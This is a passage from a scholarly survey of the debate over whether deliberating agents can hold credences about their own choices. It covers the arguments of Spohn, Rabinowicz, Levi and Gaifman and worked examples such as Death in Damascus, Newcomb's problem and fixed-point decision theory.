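Spohn's other argument is simpler, and he told Rabinowicz that he thinks it is what makes the strong thesis so plausible. Ruth's choice between the film and dinner depends on how much she likes each, which in turn depends on what she thinks each will lead to and how much she would like that. If dinner is worth 24 to her and the film 20, she will choose dinner whether her credence in choosing it is 0.1 or 0.9. Someone who watched her choices, or asked about her preferences, could not work out which credence she had. A theory of choice is meant to represent the beliefs and desires that show up in choices, so Spohn sees no sense in including a credence that doesn't affect those choices.

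He also thinks that including act credences makes Jeffrey's theory misvalue options. Jeffrey values "A or B" as an average of the values of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. Spohn prefers ice cream to fruit, and doesn't care whether the dessert menu offers only ice cream or "ice cream or fruit", since he can choose the ice cream either way. But if ice cream is worth 10 to him, fruit is worth 4, and each has a probability of 0.5, Jeffrey's average for the second menu is only 7. Spohn remarks that this average would be right if the restaurant rolled dice to decide which dessert each guest got.

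A defender of Jeffrey could answer that Spohn knows what he likes and should give ice cream a much higher probability, such as 0.95, which makes the average 9.7. Spohn agrees that if act credences made sense, the better option ought to have the higher one, but he points out that Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this. If an act is worth 20, its alternative is worth −10 and the average is 0, the better act has a probability of only 1/3. Spohn finds this unacceptable. The result seems less strange if the credence is a real prediction, since someone who has broken her diet every evening for a month may reasonably expect to break it again tonight.

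Rabinowicz agrees that act credences don't affect which option has the highest expected utility, but he gives three reasons for not banning them. One is that they do no harm. On Monday, before Ruth started thinking about the job offer, she may have had good evidence that she would accept it. When she starts to deliberate on Tuesday, she still has that evidence and remembers what she concluded from it, and starting to deliberate gives her no reason to doubt it. It is hard to see why she should have to give up her credence just because she has no use for it.

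Spohn had suggested a way round this in 1978, using the milder reading: Ruth keeps the credence but sets it aside while she is choosing. Rabinowicz compares this to the idea that the mind has separate modules for judging probabilities and making choices. But he asks why the mind would need to keep the credence out of the choosing module if it would do no damage there. The philosopher Howard Sobel commented to him that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we find that we already had an opinion. Sobel thought nobody would claim that the question had created it, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

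Rabinowicz's second reason is that act credences can help people decide what to think about. If an option looks unattractive and Ruth thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can save time by not examining it closely. The danger is that she may turn down a good option only because she expected to turn it down. But she can't examine everything, and her past choices are some guide to which options are worth the effort.

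The third reason is that act credences help to explain why people waver. As Ruth starts to lean towards an option, she becomes more confident that she will choose it. If that makes the option look worse, she leans the other way, and the process can repeat. The same thing happens to a man trying to avoid Death when Death is good at predicting where he will go.

Spohn replied to the second and third reasons in a private comment that Rabinowicz prints in a note. He wrote that both depend on treating decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which is "something entirely different". He considers decision theory entirely inadequate for describing that process, and thinks no adequate theory of it exists. A theory of choice determines which option is best given Ruth's final beliefs and desires. It doesn't describe how she formed those beliefs and desires, or how long she spent on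 each option.

This is a fair defence of Spohn's theory, but it concedes a lot. If a good theory of deliberation would include act credences, then deliberating people presumably have them, and Spohn has shown only that a theory of choice can leave them out. He came close to accepting this in 1978, when he wrote that probabilities for acts, if they exist, are not directly the concern of decision theory. Levi thinks that Spohn, like him, claims only that act credences are useless to a deliberating person, and complains that Rabinowicz makes the claim sound stronger. If Levi is right, the most important of Rabinowicz's three points is that act credences do no harm, because it challenges the inference that a deliberating person should not have them if they are useless.

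### Choices that are still to come

Spohn knew that people often talk as if they had act credences. In the 1978 book, he imagines a visitor finding him thinking about a game of correspondence chess. He tells the visitor that he will probably castle on the queen's side. If the visitor keeps asking whether he really believes this, Spohn will eventually snap that the question is whether he really wants to. Similarly, if a friend asks whether he is coming to a party tonight and he says yes, he is announcing, or perhaps promising, that he will come, not predicting it.

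A remark about the distant future is harder to explain away. In 1977 Spohn considered the sentence "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". He took it to be about the situations he might face. He thought it very unlikely that the temperature would rise above 20°C, that someone would offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts, or that shorts would suddenly become fashionable. He added that the remark is out of place as soon as he has to decide whether to wear them.

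Ledwig tests this reading on her belief that she is unlikely to run 100 metres in 9 seconds next year. The belief can't mean that she is unlikely to be in a situation where running that fast would be best, because if she were in the Olympic final, it would be best and she still couldn't do it. So Spohn's reading fails for some statements about one's future behaviour. But running 100 metres in 9 seconds is not one of her options, because she would not succeed if she chose to do it. Her example therefore doesn't show that she can have credences about things under her control.

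In *Strategic Rationality*, a 1999 research report, Spohn now let people assign probabilities to their later choices, based on the probabilities of the situations they might be in. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.02 to there being a day next winter when wearing shorts would be the best thing to do, and knows that she would wear them on such a day and no other. Then her credence in wearing shorts next winter is 0.02. Spohn had argued in 1977 that people who seem to be predicting their own acts really mean the probability of the situation, but he now used that probability to calculate a credence about the act itself.

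Rabinowicz describes this as a change of mind, since the 1978 book seems to consider extending the ban to future acts. Spohn says he had never objected to beliefs about future behaviour that one is not currently deliberating about. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also concludes that the ban is best understood as applying to acts a person can perform now, not to those that will become possible only later.

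Spohn still refused to allow a credence about the present choice. Once Ruth has worked out that dinner is the best option, she can assign probability 1 to choosing it, but this credence is a by-product of her deliberation and can't be an input to it. Spohn called his new position only a "partial reconciliation" with Jeffrey.

Spohn also drew a conclusion about free will that resembles Ginet's. While Ruth is choosing, she thinks about the effects of her act but not its causes. She therefore sees it as uncaused, and he takes this to be the basic sense in which it is free. Unlike Ginet, he is describing only how the act looks to her. In fact, his later *Reversing 30 years of discussion* develops "reflexive" decision models, which represent how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause what she does.

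Even if the ban covers only present choices, it still keeps people from predicting some later ones. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to take a new job. She would probably drive to work next year if she took it, but would probably cycle if she stayed where she is. Spohn's later view seems to let her predict whether she will drive, since that choice is for next year. But if she gives driving a probability of 0.9 if she takes the job, 0.1 if she stays, and 0.5 overall, the formula gives her a credence of 0.5 in taking the job, which the ban forbids. Until she has decided about the job, she can give a probability of driving for each option, but not an overall probability.

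## 1978 to the present: Theories in which act credences do work

Spohn's argument that act credences are useless works well for choices like Ruth's between dinner and a film, where her expectations about what she will choose don't affect which evening is better. But sometimes an agent's inclination is evidence about the world, and her act credence can then affect which option has the higher expected utility.

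### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) adapts an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death follows an appointment book, which rests on reliable predictions made weeks earlier. The man survives only if the book names the wrong city.

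Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. The book names Aleppo if he goes there and the prediction is right, or if he stays and the prediction is wrong. His credence that it names Aleppo is therefore 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This is also his chance of surviving if he stays in Damascus, so the two options compare as follows:

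survival in Damascus = 0.1 + 0.8p

survival in Aleppo = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If p is 0.7, his chance of surviving is 0.34 in Aleppo and 0.66 in Damascus, so he has a reason to stay. But if he then becomes fairly sure that he will stay, so that p falls to 0.2, the chances are 0.74 in Aleppo and 0.26 in Damascus, and he has a reason to go. The two chances are equal only when p is 0.5.

The balance moves if travelling to Aleppo has a drawback. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let travelling subtract 0.2. Going to Aleppo is now worth 0.7 − 0.8p and the other option is worth 0.1 + 0.8p, so both are worth 0.4 when p is 0.375. If the predictions were right only 60% of the time, the same reduction would move the balance to p = 0, and the man would never have a reason to lean towards Aleppo.

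These calculations follow causal decision theory, which Gibbard and Harper's paper helped to introduce. In this theory, an agent weighs outcomes by her credences about facts that her act cannot influence, such as what is already in the book. The man therefore needs a plain credence about where Death will be. But as with Ruth and the sale of her house, that credence would imply an act credence, which the strong thesis rules out, so he cannot compare the two cities.

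Jeffrey's theory, known as evidential decision theory, avoids this difficulty by using only the conditional credences. The man expects to survive with probability 0.1 wherever he goes, so he should avoid the trouble of travelling. Rabinowicz points out that a weakened version of the theory could do without act credences. The argument from Death in Damascus therefore works only if there is some reason to prefer the causal theory.

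### Newcomb's problem

The usual reason is Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ruth can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that her credence that the million is there is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. On Jeffrey's theory, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so she should take one.

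Causal decision theorists answer that the million is either already there or not. If m is Ruth's plain credence that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000m and taking both is worth $1,000,000m + $1,000. Her act credence affects m, but taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever m is. Newcomb's problem is therefore a reason to use the causal theory, but Ruth doesn't need an act credence to solve it.

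Jeffrey came to think that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, meaning one she would still endorse once she had decided on it. If Ruth decides to take one box, her credence that the million is there rises to 0.9, so taking both boxes would be worth $901,000 and taking one would be worth $900,000. If she decides to take both, her credence falls to 0.1, and taking both would be worth $101,000 and taking one $100,000. Only taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable.

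In Death in Damascus, neither option is ratifiable, because deciding on either city is a reason to prefer the other. The rule can also give odd advice when there is a ratifiable option. *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (Harper 2022) discusses an example that Andy Egan credits to Anil Gupta. Cigar smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would tend to be better off smoking cigars, but both groups would do worst by not smoking. Nonsmokers are best off not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, yet someone inclined to smoke cigars has good evidence that it would be the worst option for her.

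Ellery Eells tried to reconcile Jeffrey's theory with the causal one through introspection. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates Eells's idea with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is normally evidence that a person has the gene. But if the gene makes people smoke only by making them like cigarettes, someone who already knows how much she likes them learns nothing more about her genes by lighting one. Similarly, Eells thought that whatever the predictor relied on could affect Ruth's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice is no further evidence about the million, and Jeffrey's theory also favours taking both boxes.

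David Lewis objected that this helps only people who know their own beliefs and desires. Someone who can't tell how strong her desires are may still face Newcomb's problem. Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice idealises, and that it is fair to compare the best versions of the two theories. But Eells also needed to explain how a person comes to know her final beliefs and desires, since these may change as she deliberates.

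### Deliberation as repeated revision

Brian Skyrms developed a model of this process at length in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with some act credences, calculates the expected utility of each option, and becomes more confident that she will choose the better one. Her new act credences may change what she believes about the world, so she recalculates the expected utilities. She stops when another round would change nothing.

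Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one of Skyrms's rules for making the revision. The agent multiplies her credence in each act by that act's expected utility and divides by the average expected utility of all her options, weighted by her current act credences. If the man in Damascus starts with p = 0.7 and travel is free, the average is

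0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.436,

and his new credence in going to Aleppo is

0.7 × 0.34 / 0.436 = 0.546.

At 0.546 he has a 0.463 chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 0.537 chance in Damascus. A second revision takes him to 0.509, and further revisions bring him closer to 0.5.

Some rules for revising credences never reach the balance. If the man became certain each time that he would choose whichever city currently looked better, his credence would go from 0.7 to 0, then to 1, then back to 0, and so on. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proves that in problems of this kind the agent always approaches the balance if she revises her credences continuously. If she revises them in steps, she may need to notice that her credences are cycling and make smaller changes each time.

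Skyrms also used the model against Eells. He assumed that the gap between Ruth's two conditional credences in the million would close as she became certain which choice she would make. With these sums, Jeffrey's theory favours one box as long as the gap is more than 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. If Ruth starts out undecided, she leans increasingly towards one box until the gap has shrunk to 0.001. The options are then equally good, so she stops, nearly but not quite certain that she will take one box.

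Huttegger thinks Ruth has no reason to stop there. As long as her choice would be evidence about the million, she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, the gap keeps closing even when the two options are equally good. Once the gap is below 0.001, taking both boxes is better, and Ruth eventually becomes certain she will do that. Huttegger allows that the gap may stay open if Ruth thinks the predictor knows about influences on her choice that she can't discover by reflection.

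Khan shows that Huttegger's method doesn't settle Death in Damascus when the journey makes going to Aleppo worth 0.2 less. The man starts with a credence of 0.9 that Death will be in Aleppo given that he goes there, and 0.1 given that he stays. If the two credences move towards each other at the same rate, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 0.5 and going is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so he becomes certain that he will stay. But if only the higher credence changed, they would meet at 0.1, and going would be worth 0.7 and staying 0.1. Khan finds the first route more plausible, because both starting credences come from the same reliable predictor. That route doesn't lead to the causal theory's balance, where his credence that he will go is 0.375.

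### Whether to choose only at the balance

Egan argued in 2007 that cases like these refute causal decision theory. In Joyce's version of one of them, a person is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Of the 30% of people who have a certain brain lesion, 70% shoot, but they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0.

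At first the would-be assassin's credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the causal theory seems to favour it. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if she finds herself about to shoot, she should expect to miss. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan makes her choose before she has used all her evidence. Her preference for shooting is itself evidence that she has the lesion, and she can take it into account without giving anything up. As Harper reports, Joyce compares choosing too early to asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one face down in front of you. She should keep revising until her credence in having the lesion is 0.5, when shooting and not shooting are both worth 0 and she may do either.

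Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, agrees with much of this but doesn't think a deliberator has to reach the balance. The causal theory evaluates her options at every moment, using the beliefs she has then. If thinking longer has drawbacks, she can reasonably act sooner. Armendt adds that anyone who sees where the deliberation is heading can save time by just picking an option. This makes act credences less important in practice, since the man in Damascus can realise that he will end up indifferent without working out that the balance is at 0.375.

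A coin raises a harder problem for Joyce. When p is 0.5, the man in Damascus gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city. But he also believes that the book is right about 90% of people, so his overall credence that he will survive is only 0.1. If he could let a coin decide, and the predictor couldn't foresee how it would land, his chance really would be 0.5. Arif Ahmed objects that a causal decision theorist would pay nothing for the coin, even if the predictor were never wrong. Joyce answers that the man would be buying what he already has, since each city offers him an even chance when p is 0.5. Harper finds Joyce's case persuasive enough to consider giving up his own view that rational choices must be ratifiable, but says he would still be unwilling to just pick a city if the predictor were perfect.

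### Choosing a belief that comes true

Skyrms's agent revises her credences and then acts, whereas in fixed-point decision theory the decision consists entirely of settling on a credence. Demski developed the theory with Scott Garrabrant and others, and describes it in *FixDT* (2023).

Let q be the agent's credence in some event, and let f(q) be the probability of the event if the agent has that credence. The agent knows f and must settle on a value of q for which f(q) = q. At such a value, called a fixed point, holding the credence doesn't make it inaccurate. If there are several fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

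Suppose a robot's motor runs if the robot's credence that the motor will run is above 0.5, and otherwise stays off. The only fixed points are 0 and 1. A credence of 0.8, for example, is not a fixed point, because it would make the motor certain to run. If running is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0, the robot settles on 1 and the motor runs. The robot's actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its beliefs, so it doesn't need to send the motor a separate command or have a list of possible actions.

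If the wiring were reversed, the motor would do the opposite of what the robot believed it would do, just as Askell's Bob does the opposite of what the machine predicts, and there would be no fixed point. Demski avoids this by requiring maps without jumps.

The robot needs to know how the motor responds to its beliefs, and Demski doubts it could learn this. Suppose the motor's actual chance of running is 3q² − 2q³, where q is the robot's credence that it will run. This map has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot gives equal weight to this map and to a mistaken one, on which the chance is q/2. The only fixed point of the averaged map is 0, so the robot expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both maps predicted this perfectly, so the robot has no reason to trust the mistaken one less, and the same thing can happen every day. The robot could learn more by expecting the motor to run,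 but it can't adopt that belief as an experiment, because the averaged map implies that the belief would be false.

Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn about some fixed points if its beliefs come close enough to them. With the actual map, a credence of 0.6 makes the chance of running 0.648, so the evidence pushes the robot's credence up towards 1. The evidence also pushes a credence slightly above or below 0.5 further from 0.5. Demski calls fixed points like 1 attractive and those like 0.5 repulsive, and suspects that agents can learn about only the attractive ones.

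Attractive fixed points can be bad. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. About 5% more runs occur than it forecasts, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The network could cut each forecast by 10%, but then it would stop reporting what it believes, and viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

A reviewer of Demski's post sees little wrong with keeping to attractive fixed points. The reviewer describes an agent that controls one of two systems but doesn't know which, while the other behaves like a fair coin. The agent can find out which one it controls by watching which does what it expects. This case is more hopeful than the robot's, because the agent already knows that it controls something.

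*Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026) presents a related, informal model in which beliefs, goals and actions are aspects of the same thing, and each belief mainly needs to fit with its neighbours. An agent that makes only small local adjustments could get stuck with a poor set of beliefs, whereas Demski's agent compares all the fixed points that it knows of and can move directly to the best one.

### Whether the numbers are credences

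All these models assign numbers to acts, but such a number could measure how strongly someone is inclined to do something rather than how confident she is that she will do it. Joyce thinks the would-be assassin's act probabilities are predictions while she is deliberating, but that at the balance they measure the relative strength of her motives and are "no longer straight predictions". She may believe that 40% of people with her motives shoot without having a credence of 0.4 that she will shoot.

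Even the figure of 40% depends on which beliefs she holds fixed. The balance is at 40% if she keeps her belief that 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot. It is at 60% if she instead keeps her belief that 75% of shooters and 12.5% of non-shooters have the lesion. Joyce prefers 40%, but says he has no principled argument against 60%.

Joyce borrows his interpretation from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who took the probabilities in one player's strategy to be the other player's credences about her. Joyce admits that there is no other player in the assassin's case. Aumann's work also needs ordinary act credences. Rabinowicz notes that in one argument, from 1987, Aumann assigns each player a probability for every combination of the players' actions, which fixes a probability for her own. Rabinowicz doubts that the strong thesis would damage game theory much, but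 mentions this argument as a possible exception.

In fixed-point decision theory, a robot's credence about what it will do works like both a prediction and an intention, because it has to match what happens and also makes the motor run. Joyce similarly holds that people's beliefs about their own decisions can make themselves true.

Death in Damascus is a better test because the man has to use the number to infer where Death will be. Suppose his inclination towards Aleppo has a strength of 0.7 on some scale, but he knows that 95% of people with that inclination go. He should use 0.95, which gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86 that Death will be in Aleppo. Using 0.7 would give 0.66, which is too low. He needs his credence that he will go to do the calculation, and the strength of his inclination matters only as evidence that he will go.

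A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the man doesn't need to predict what he will do. If he knows that the book names Aleppo for 86% of people with his current inclination, he can infer from that inclination where Death will probably be. A plain credence of 0.86 that the book names Aleppo would normally imply an act credence. But if Eells is right, once the man knows his own mind, whether he goes or stays is no further evidence about the book, so no act credence follows.

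This reply fails if the predictor knows something about the man that the man can't discover by introspection. The man's choice is then still evidence about what is written in the book, and any unconditional credence about where Death will be commits him to a credence about where he himself will go.

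## 1989 to 2007: Levi's argument that self-prediction empties rational choice

Levi agreed with Spohn that act credences are useless to a deliberating person, but he also thought that using them would make rules of rational choice empty. If Ruth let her act credences guide her betting, he argued, she would have to conclude that her worse option was not open to her. A rule to choose the better option would then have nothing to exclude. He presented this argument in *Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice* (1989) and *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991), and reprinted both essays in his 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*. He defended it against Rabinowicz in 2007.

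### Why the rules have to exclude something

People use principles of rationality to explain and predict behaviour, and also to criticise and guide their own decisions. In the 1989 essay, Levi argues that a principle people use for self-criticism cannot also be a law that predicts what they do. Suppose the new job is worth 70 to Ruth and staying put is worth 50. Under the rule of maximising expected utility, she should take the job, and if the rule is also a law about her behaviour, she will take it. If she believes the law and can do the calculation, she is certain that she will not stay. On Levi's view, staying is then no longer one of her options, so she cannot use the rule to reject it.

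In *The mind we do not change*, an essay on Levi's philosophy, Hinzen explains that Levi sees people as trying to be rational rather than as rational beings, and that they often fail because of poor memory, emotional stress or conflicting motives. These failures do not refute the standard of rationality, just as a broken promise is still a promise. But to apply the standard to herself, Ruth has to see at least one option as both open to her and wrong.

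### The argument in steps

Levi assumes that Ruth has act credences and bets according to them. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she takes the job. She decides on the bet and the job together, so she has four options. The table gives the utility of each option at three prices for the bet.

| Option | Bet costs 6 | Bet costs 10 | Bet costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet and take the job | 74 | 70 | 68 |
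| Refuse the bet and take the job | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Buy the bet and stay | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Refuse the bet and stay | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At a price of 6, Ruth does best by buying the bet and taking the job. At 10 she only gets her money back, but she loses nothing by buying. At 12 she should refuse. The most she will pay is therefore 10, the full payout, and her betting rate is 10/10 = 1. Levi's argument continues as follows:

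1. If her betting rate is her credence, she gives a probability of 1 to taking the job and 0 to staying.
2. She is therefore certain that she will not stay.
3. An option that she is certain not to take is not open to her.
4. So the only option open to her is the admissible one.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the rules of rational choice never exclude anything.

Levi doesn't think a probability of 1 always amounts to certainty, so he needs a reason for the second step. His reason is that Ruth would pay exactly the full payout for a bet, not an infinitesimal amount less. The third step is the weak thesis. Levi rejects the conclusion in the fifth step, so he gives up the assumption that Ruth has act credences and bets according to them.

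### Doing two things together and doing each alone

Rabinowicz objects that Ruth's willingness to buy the bet and take the job together doesn't show that she would buy the bet considered by itself. Suppose her credence that she will take the job is 0.8. A bet that costs 10 and pays 10 if she takes the job is then worth only 8 to her, so buying it has an expected value of −2.

He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, and would rather do both than only swerve. But a motorist who isn't sure she will swerve should not accelerate.

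Levi replies that this doubt does not arise in his example, because buying the bet and taking the job is one of Ruth's four options, and she would carry it out if she chose to. If she considers the bet by itself, she must be treating the job as outside her control. She can then assign a probability of 0.8 to taking the job, but she is no longer deliberating about whether to take it. Levi also denies that there is a price Ruth would pay for the bet "period", as Rabinowicz puts it, because the price depends on what she knows and controls.

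This reply explains why Ruth would pay the full payout, but it doesn't show that she is certain she will take the job. She can be sure she will carry out whichever combination she chooses while doubting which one she will choose. She can also have a credence without a matching betting rate, as Rabinowicz answered Spohn.

Rabinowicz also asks what happens when two options are equally good. Suppose taking the job and staying are both worth 60, and Ruth can buy a bet on either but not on both. If she pays 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she takes the job, she can take the job and still end up with 60. The same is true of a bet on staying. By Levi's method both betting rates are 1, but the probabilities of two incompatible acts can't add up to 2. Rabinowicz points out that this contradiction would establish the strong thesis without the weak one, which is more than Levi claimed for his argument.

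Levi agrees the result would be absurd, but denies that it follows. He says no rational person would pay the full payout for bets on both acts, and that Ruth's indifference doesn't determine how much she should pay for either. Her indifference determines only the betting rate for her doing one or the other, which is 1. But in Rabinowicz's example she never has to buy both bets. If someone offers her only the bet on taking the job, Levi's own method sets her highest price at 10.

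The size of the bet causes another problem. Levi considers the most Ruth would pay for a bet, but a betting rate is supposed to come from a price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling. When the job is worth 70 and staying is worth 50, the two prices are equal for a payout of 10, but not for a payout of 100. At a price of 60, Ruth could buy the larger bet and take the job, which is worth 70 + 100 − 60 = 110, or sell it and stay, which is worth 50 + 60 = 110. She is therefore indifferent at a rate of 0.6, and comes out ahead either way because she decides who wins the bet. With a payout of 30, the rate is 25/30, or about 0.83. A rate that changes with the payout cannot be her credence.

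### The premise that carries the weight

Levi claims that an agent's credences about their own acts are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. In 2007 he adds that he always meant his argument to depend on the assumption that a credence is a betting rate. He doesn't blame Rabinowicz for missing this, since the earlier versions didn't say so.

The argument relies mostly on that assumption. Without it, the table shows that Ruth prefers the job and controls whether she takes it, but not that her credence in staying is 0. The steps about open options and empty rules depend on that credence, so they can't be applied.

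Those steps can also be disputed. Hieronymi would say that Ruth can be certain she will take the job and still have the decision to make. Rabinowicz mentions Erik Carlson's more cautious version of the weak thesis, on which an option is closed only if the agent believes she would not take it even if she thought about it. This wouldn't help Ruth much, because she would still reject staying after thinking about it. One could also accept that the rules never exclude anything. Levi concedes that this would not be a contradiction, but he thinks it would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice".

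Another possible objection is that Levi starts with someone who already prefers one option, whereas Ruth may spend most of the week working out which is better. Hinzen's account suggests how Levi could answer. Levi treats beliefs as commitments, so a person can be committed to a conclusion she hasn't drawn yet. If Ruth's beliefs and values favour the job, she is already committed to preferring it. But then she is also only committed to being certain about her choice, and may in fact be quite unsure what she will do.

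Levi ties credences to betting rates because he thinks probabilities are for calculating expected utilities. He applies this to scientific inquiry too, since he regards changing one's beliefs as a kind of choice. He accepts other measures of belief for other purposes, including one based on Shackle's work that helps a person decide when she is confident enough to accept a claim outright. So under his argument, Ruth can still have some degree of belief about what she will do, as long as it is not a probability she uses to value her options.

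Death in Damascus is a difficult case for this view because the man's act credence, his degree of belief about which option he will choose, does affect the expected utilities of his options. Levi could refuse to count this as a proper decision problem, as he does with Newcomb's problem. But if his only reason were that the problem requires act credences, he would be assuming what he needs to prove.

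### A route to the same rule without bets

Haim Gaifman, a colleague of Levi's at Columbia, supported the rule against using act credences with an argument that doesn't mention betting rates. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares some puzzles about choice to the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Suppose Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total, and a trustworthy man promises him a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. If Adam takes one box to get the bonus, his choice is rational, so he doesn't get it. If he takes both boxes because that now seems to be the irrational choice, that choice becomes rational too, and he again gets no bonus.

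Gaifman's solution is the principle that a person's reasons for doing something may refer to the act but not to her choosing it. Adam's reason for taking both boxes is that $20 is more than $10. He has to ignore the bonus because it depends on how he chooses. An act credence also refers to a person's own choosing, so it can't be one of her reasons either.

In a more realistic example, a friend asks Eve for a loan. Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting people, warns her that the friend probably won't repay it, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. On Eve's own estimates lending is worth 8.9, on Cassandra's it is worth −3.3, and refusing is worth 0. Eve gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2, so lending is worth

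0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86,

and she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction wrong. If that lowered her weight to 0.7, lending would be worth 0.3 × 8.9 − 0.7 × 3.3 = 0.36, and Eve should lend. Lending would make Cassandra right and raise her weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse after all.

Gaifman says that Eve can't take advice from an expert and use her response to that same advice as evidence of how good the expert is. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse the loan. This advice is sensible, but the loop alone doesn't prove it's the only possible answer. Someone who accepts Skyrms's model could let Eve revise her credence in lending until both options looked equally good.

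Gaifman makes an exception for acts that send a message to someone else. You might meet a friend at the airport, even though she doesn't need your help, so that she will know you chose to come. He also discusses someone who, like Ruth, estimates the probability that she will accept a job offer. He suggests that we can see her as having handed the decision to a partner who acts on feelings and inclinations, and as predicting what the partner will do. This is close to Levi's view that a person who predicts her choice treats it as outside her control. But Gaifman thinks a theory can safely include act credences as long as they don't affect the deliberation. His principle restricts what Ruth may use as a reason, but she can still have a credence of 0.8.

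### Jeffrey's theory and Newcomb's problem

Rabinowicz doubted that the strong thesis would make much difference to theories of choice. Levi replied that its consequences were "legion". One is that Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable, since it gives every proposition a probability. Theories like Fishburn's, which use only the probabilities of outcomes given each act, are unaffected, and Levi counts Savage's theory as a special case of these.

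Jeffrey later moved some way towards this position. Rabinowicz quotes him as writing in 1996 that a person may assign probabilities to some propositions and none to others. But Jeffrey's theory derives a person's probabilities from her preferences among propositions, so it can leave large gaps in the probabilities only if it also allows gaps in the preferences.

Levi also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. As he describes it, Ruth knows how likely she is to take one box given that the predictor has predicted she will, but she needs to know how likely that prediction is given that she takes one box. To work out the second probability from the first, she needs an unconditional credence about what the predictor has predicted.

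Suppose Ruth thinks that 90% of the predictor's one-box predictions and 90% of his two-box predictions are correct. If she gives even odds to his having predicted one box, she has a credence of 0.9 that the million is there if she takes one box, and Jeffrey's theory tells her to take one. But if she thinks he predicts one box only once in 10,000 times, taking one box makes the probability of the million only

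(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009.

Taking one box is then worth about $899 and taking both about $1,011, so under Jeffrey's theory she should take both. In each case, her credence about the prediction also fixes her act credence, at 0.5 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, which the strong thesis forbids.

But the problem can also start with Ruth's credences about the million given each choice, as it does in Huttegger's version. She can then compare her options on either theory without an act credence, and the two theories still disagree. Levi's objection works against his own version of the problem but not against Huttegger's.

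If Ruth judges that her choice has no bearing on what is in the closed box, Gaifman's principle forbids her to treat the choice as evidence about the contents, so she should take both boxes. This doesn't fully settle the problem, because it depends on her judgment, and Gaifman asks whether she could still make that judgment after seeing many people take one box and become rich.

### Plans with several stages

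In the 1991 essay, Levi disputed the economist Peter Hammond's claim that someone who faces a series of choices can treat each complete plan as a single option. Hammond used this claim to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thinks conflicting values can reasonably leave some options unranked, so he had a reason to reject the claim.

Suppose if Ruth takes the job, she will have to choose next year whether to finish a training course. Taking the job is worth 80 to her if she finishes the course and 30 if she drops it, and staying where she is is worth 50. If she can choose a whole plan on Friday, she should choose to take the job and finish the course. But if she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she will drop the course, taking the job is worth only 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45, and she should stay.

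On Levi's view, Ruth's only options on Friday are taking the job and staying put. Finishing the course won't become an option until next year, so for now she can predict whether she will do it. If the whole plan were an option on Friday, finishing the course would be part of what she was deciding, and under the strong thesis she would not be allowed to give it a probability.

This is a reasonable way to treat plans, but it doesn't depend on the strong thesis. Someone who accepts act credences can also say that on Friday Ruth does not control her later choice.

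### Correlated equilibrium

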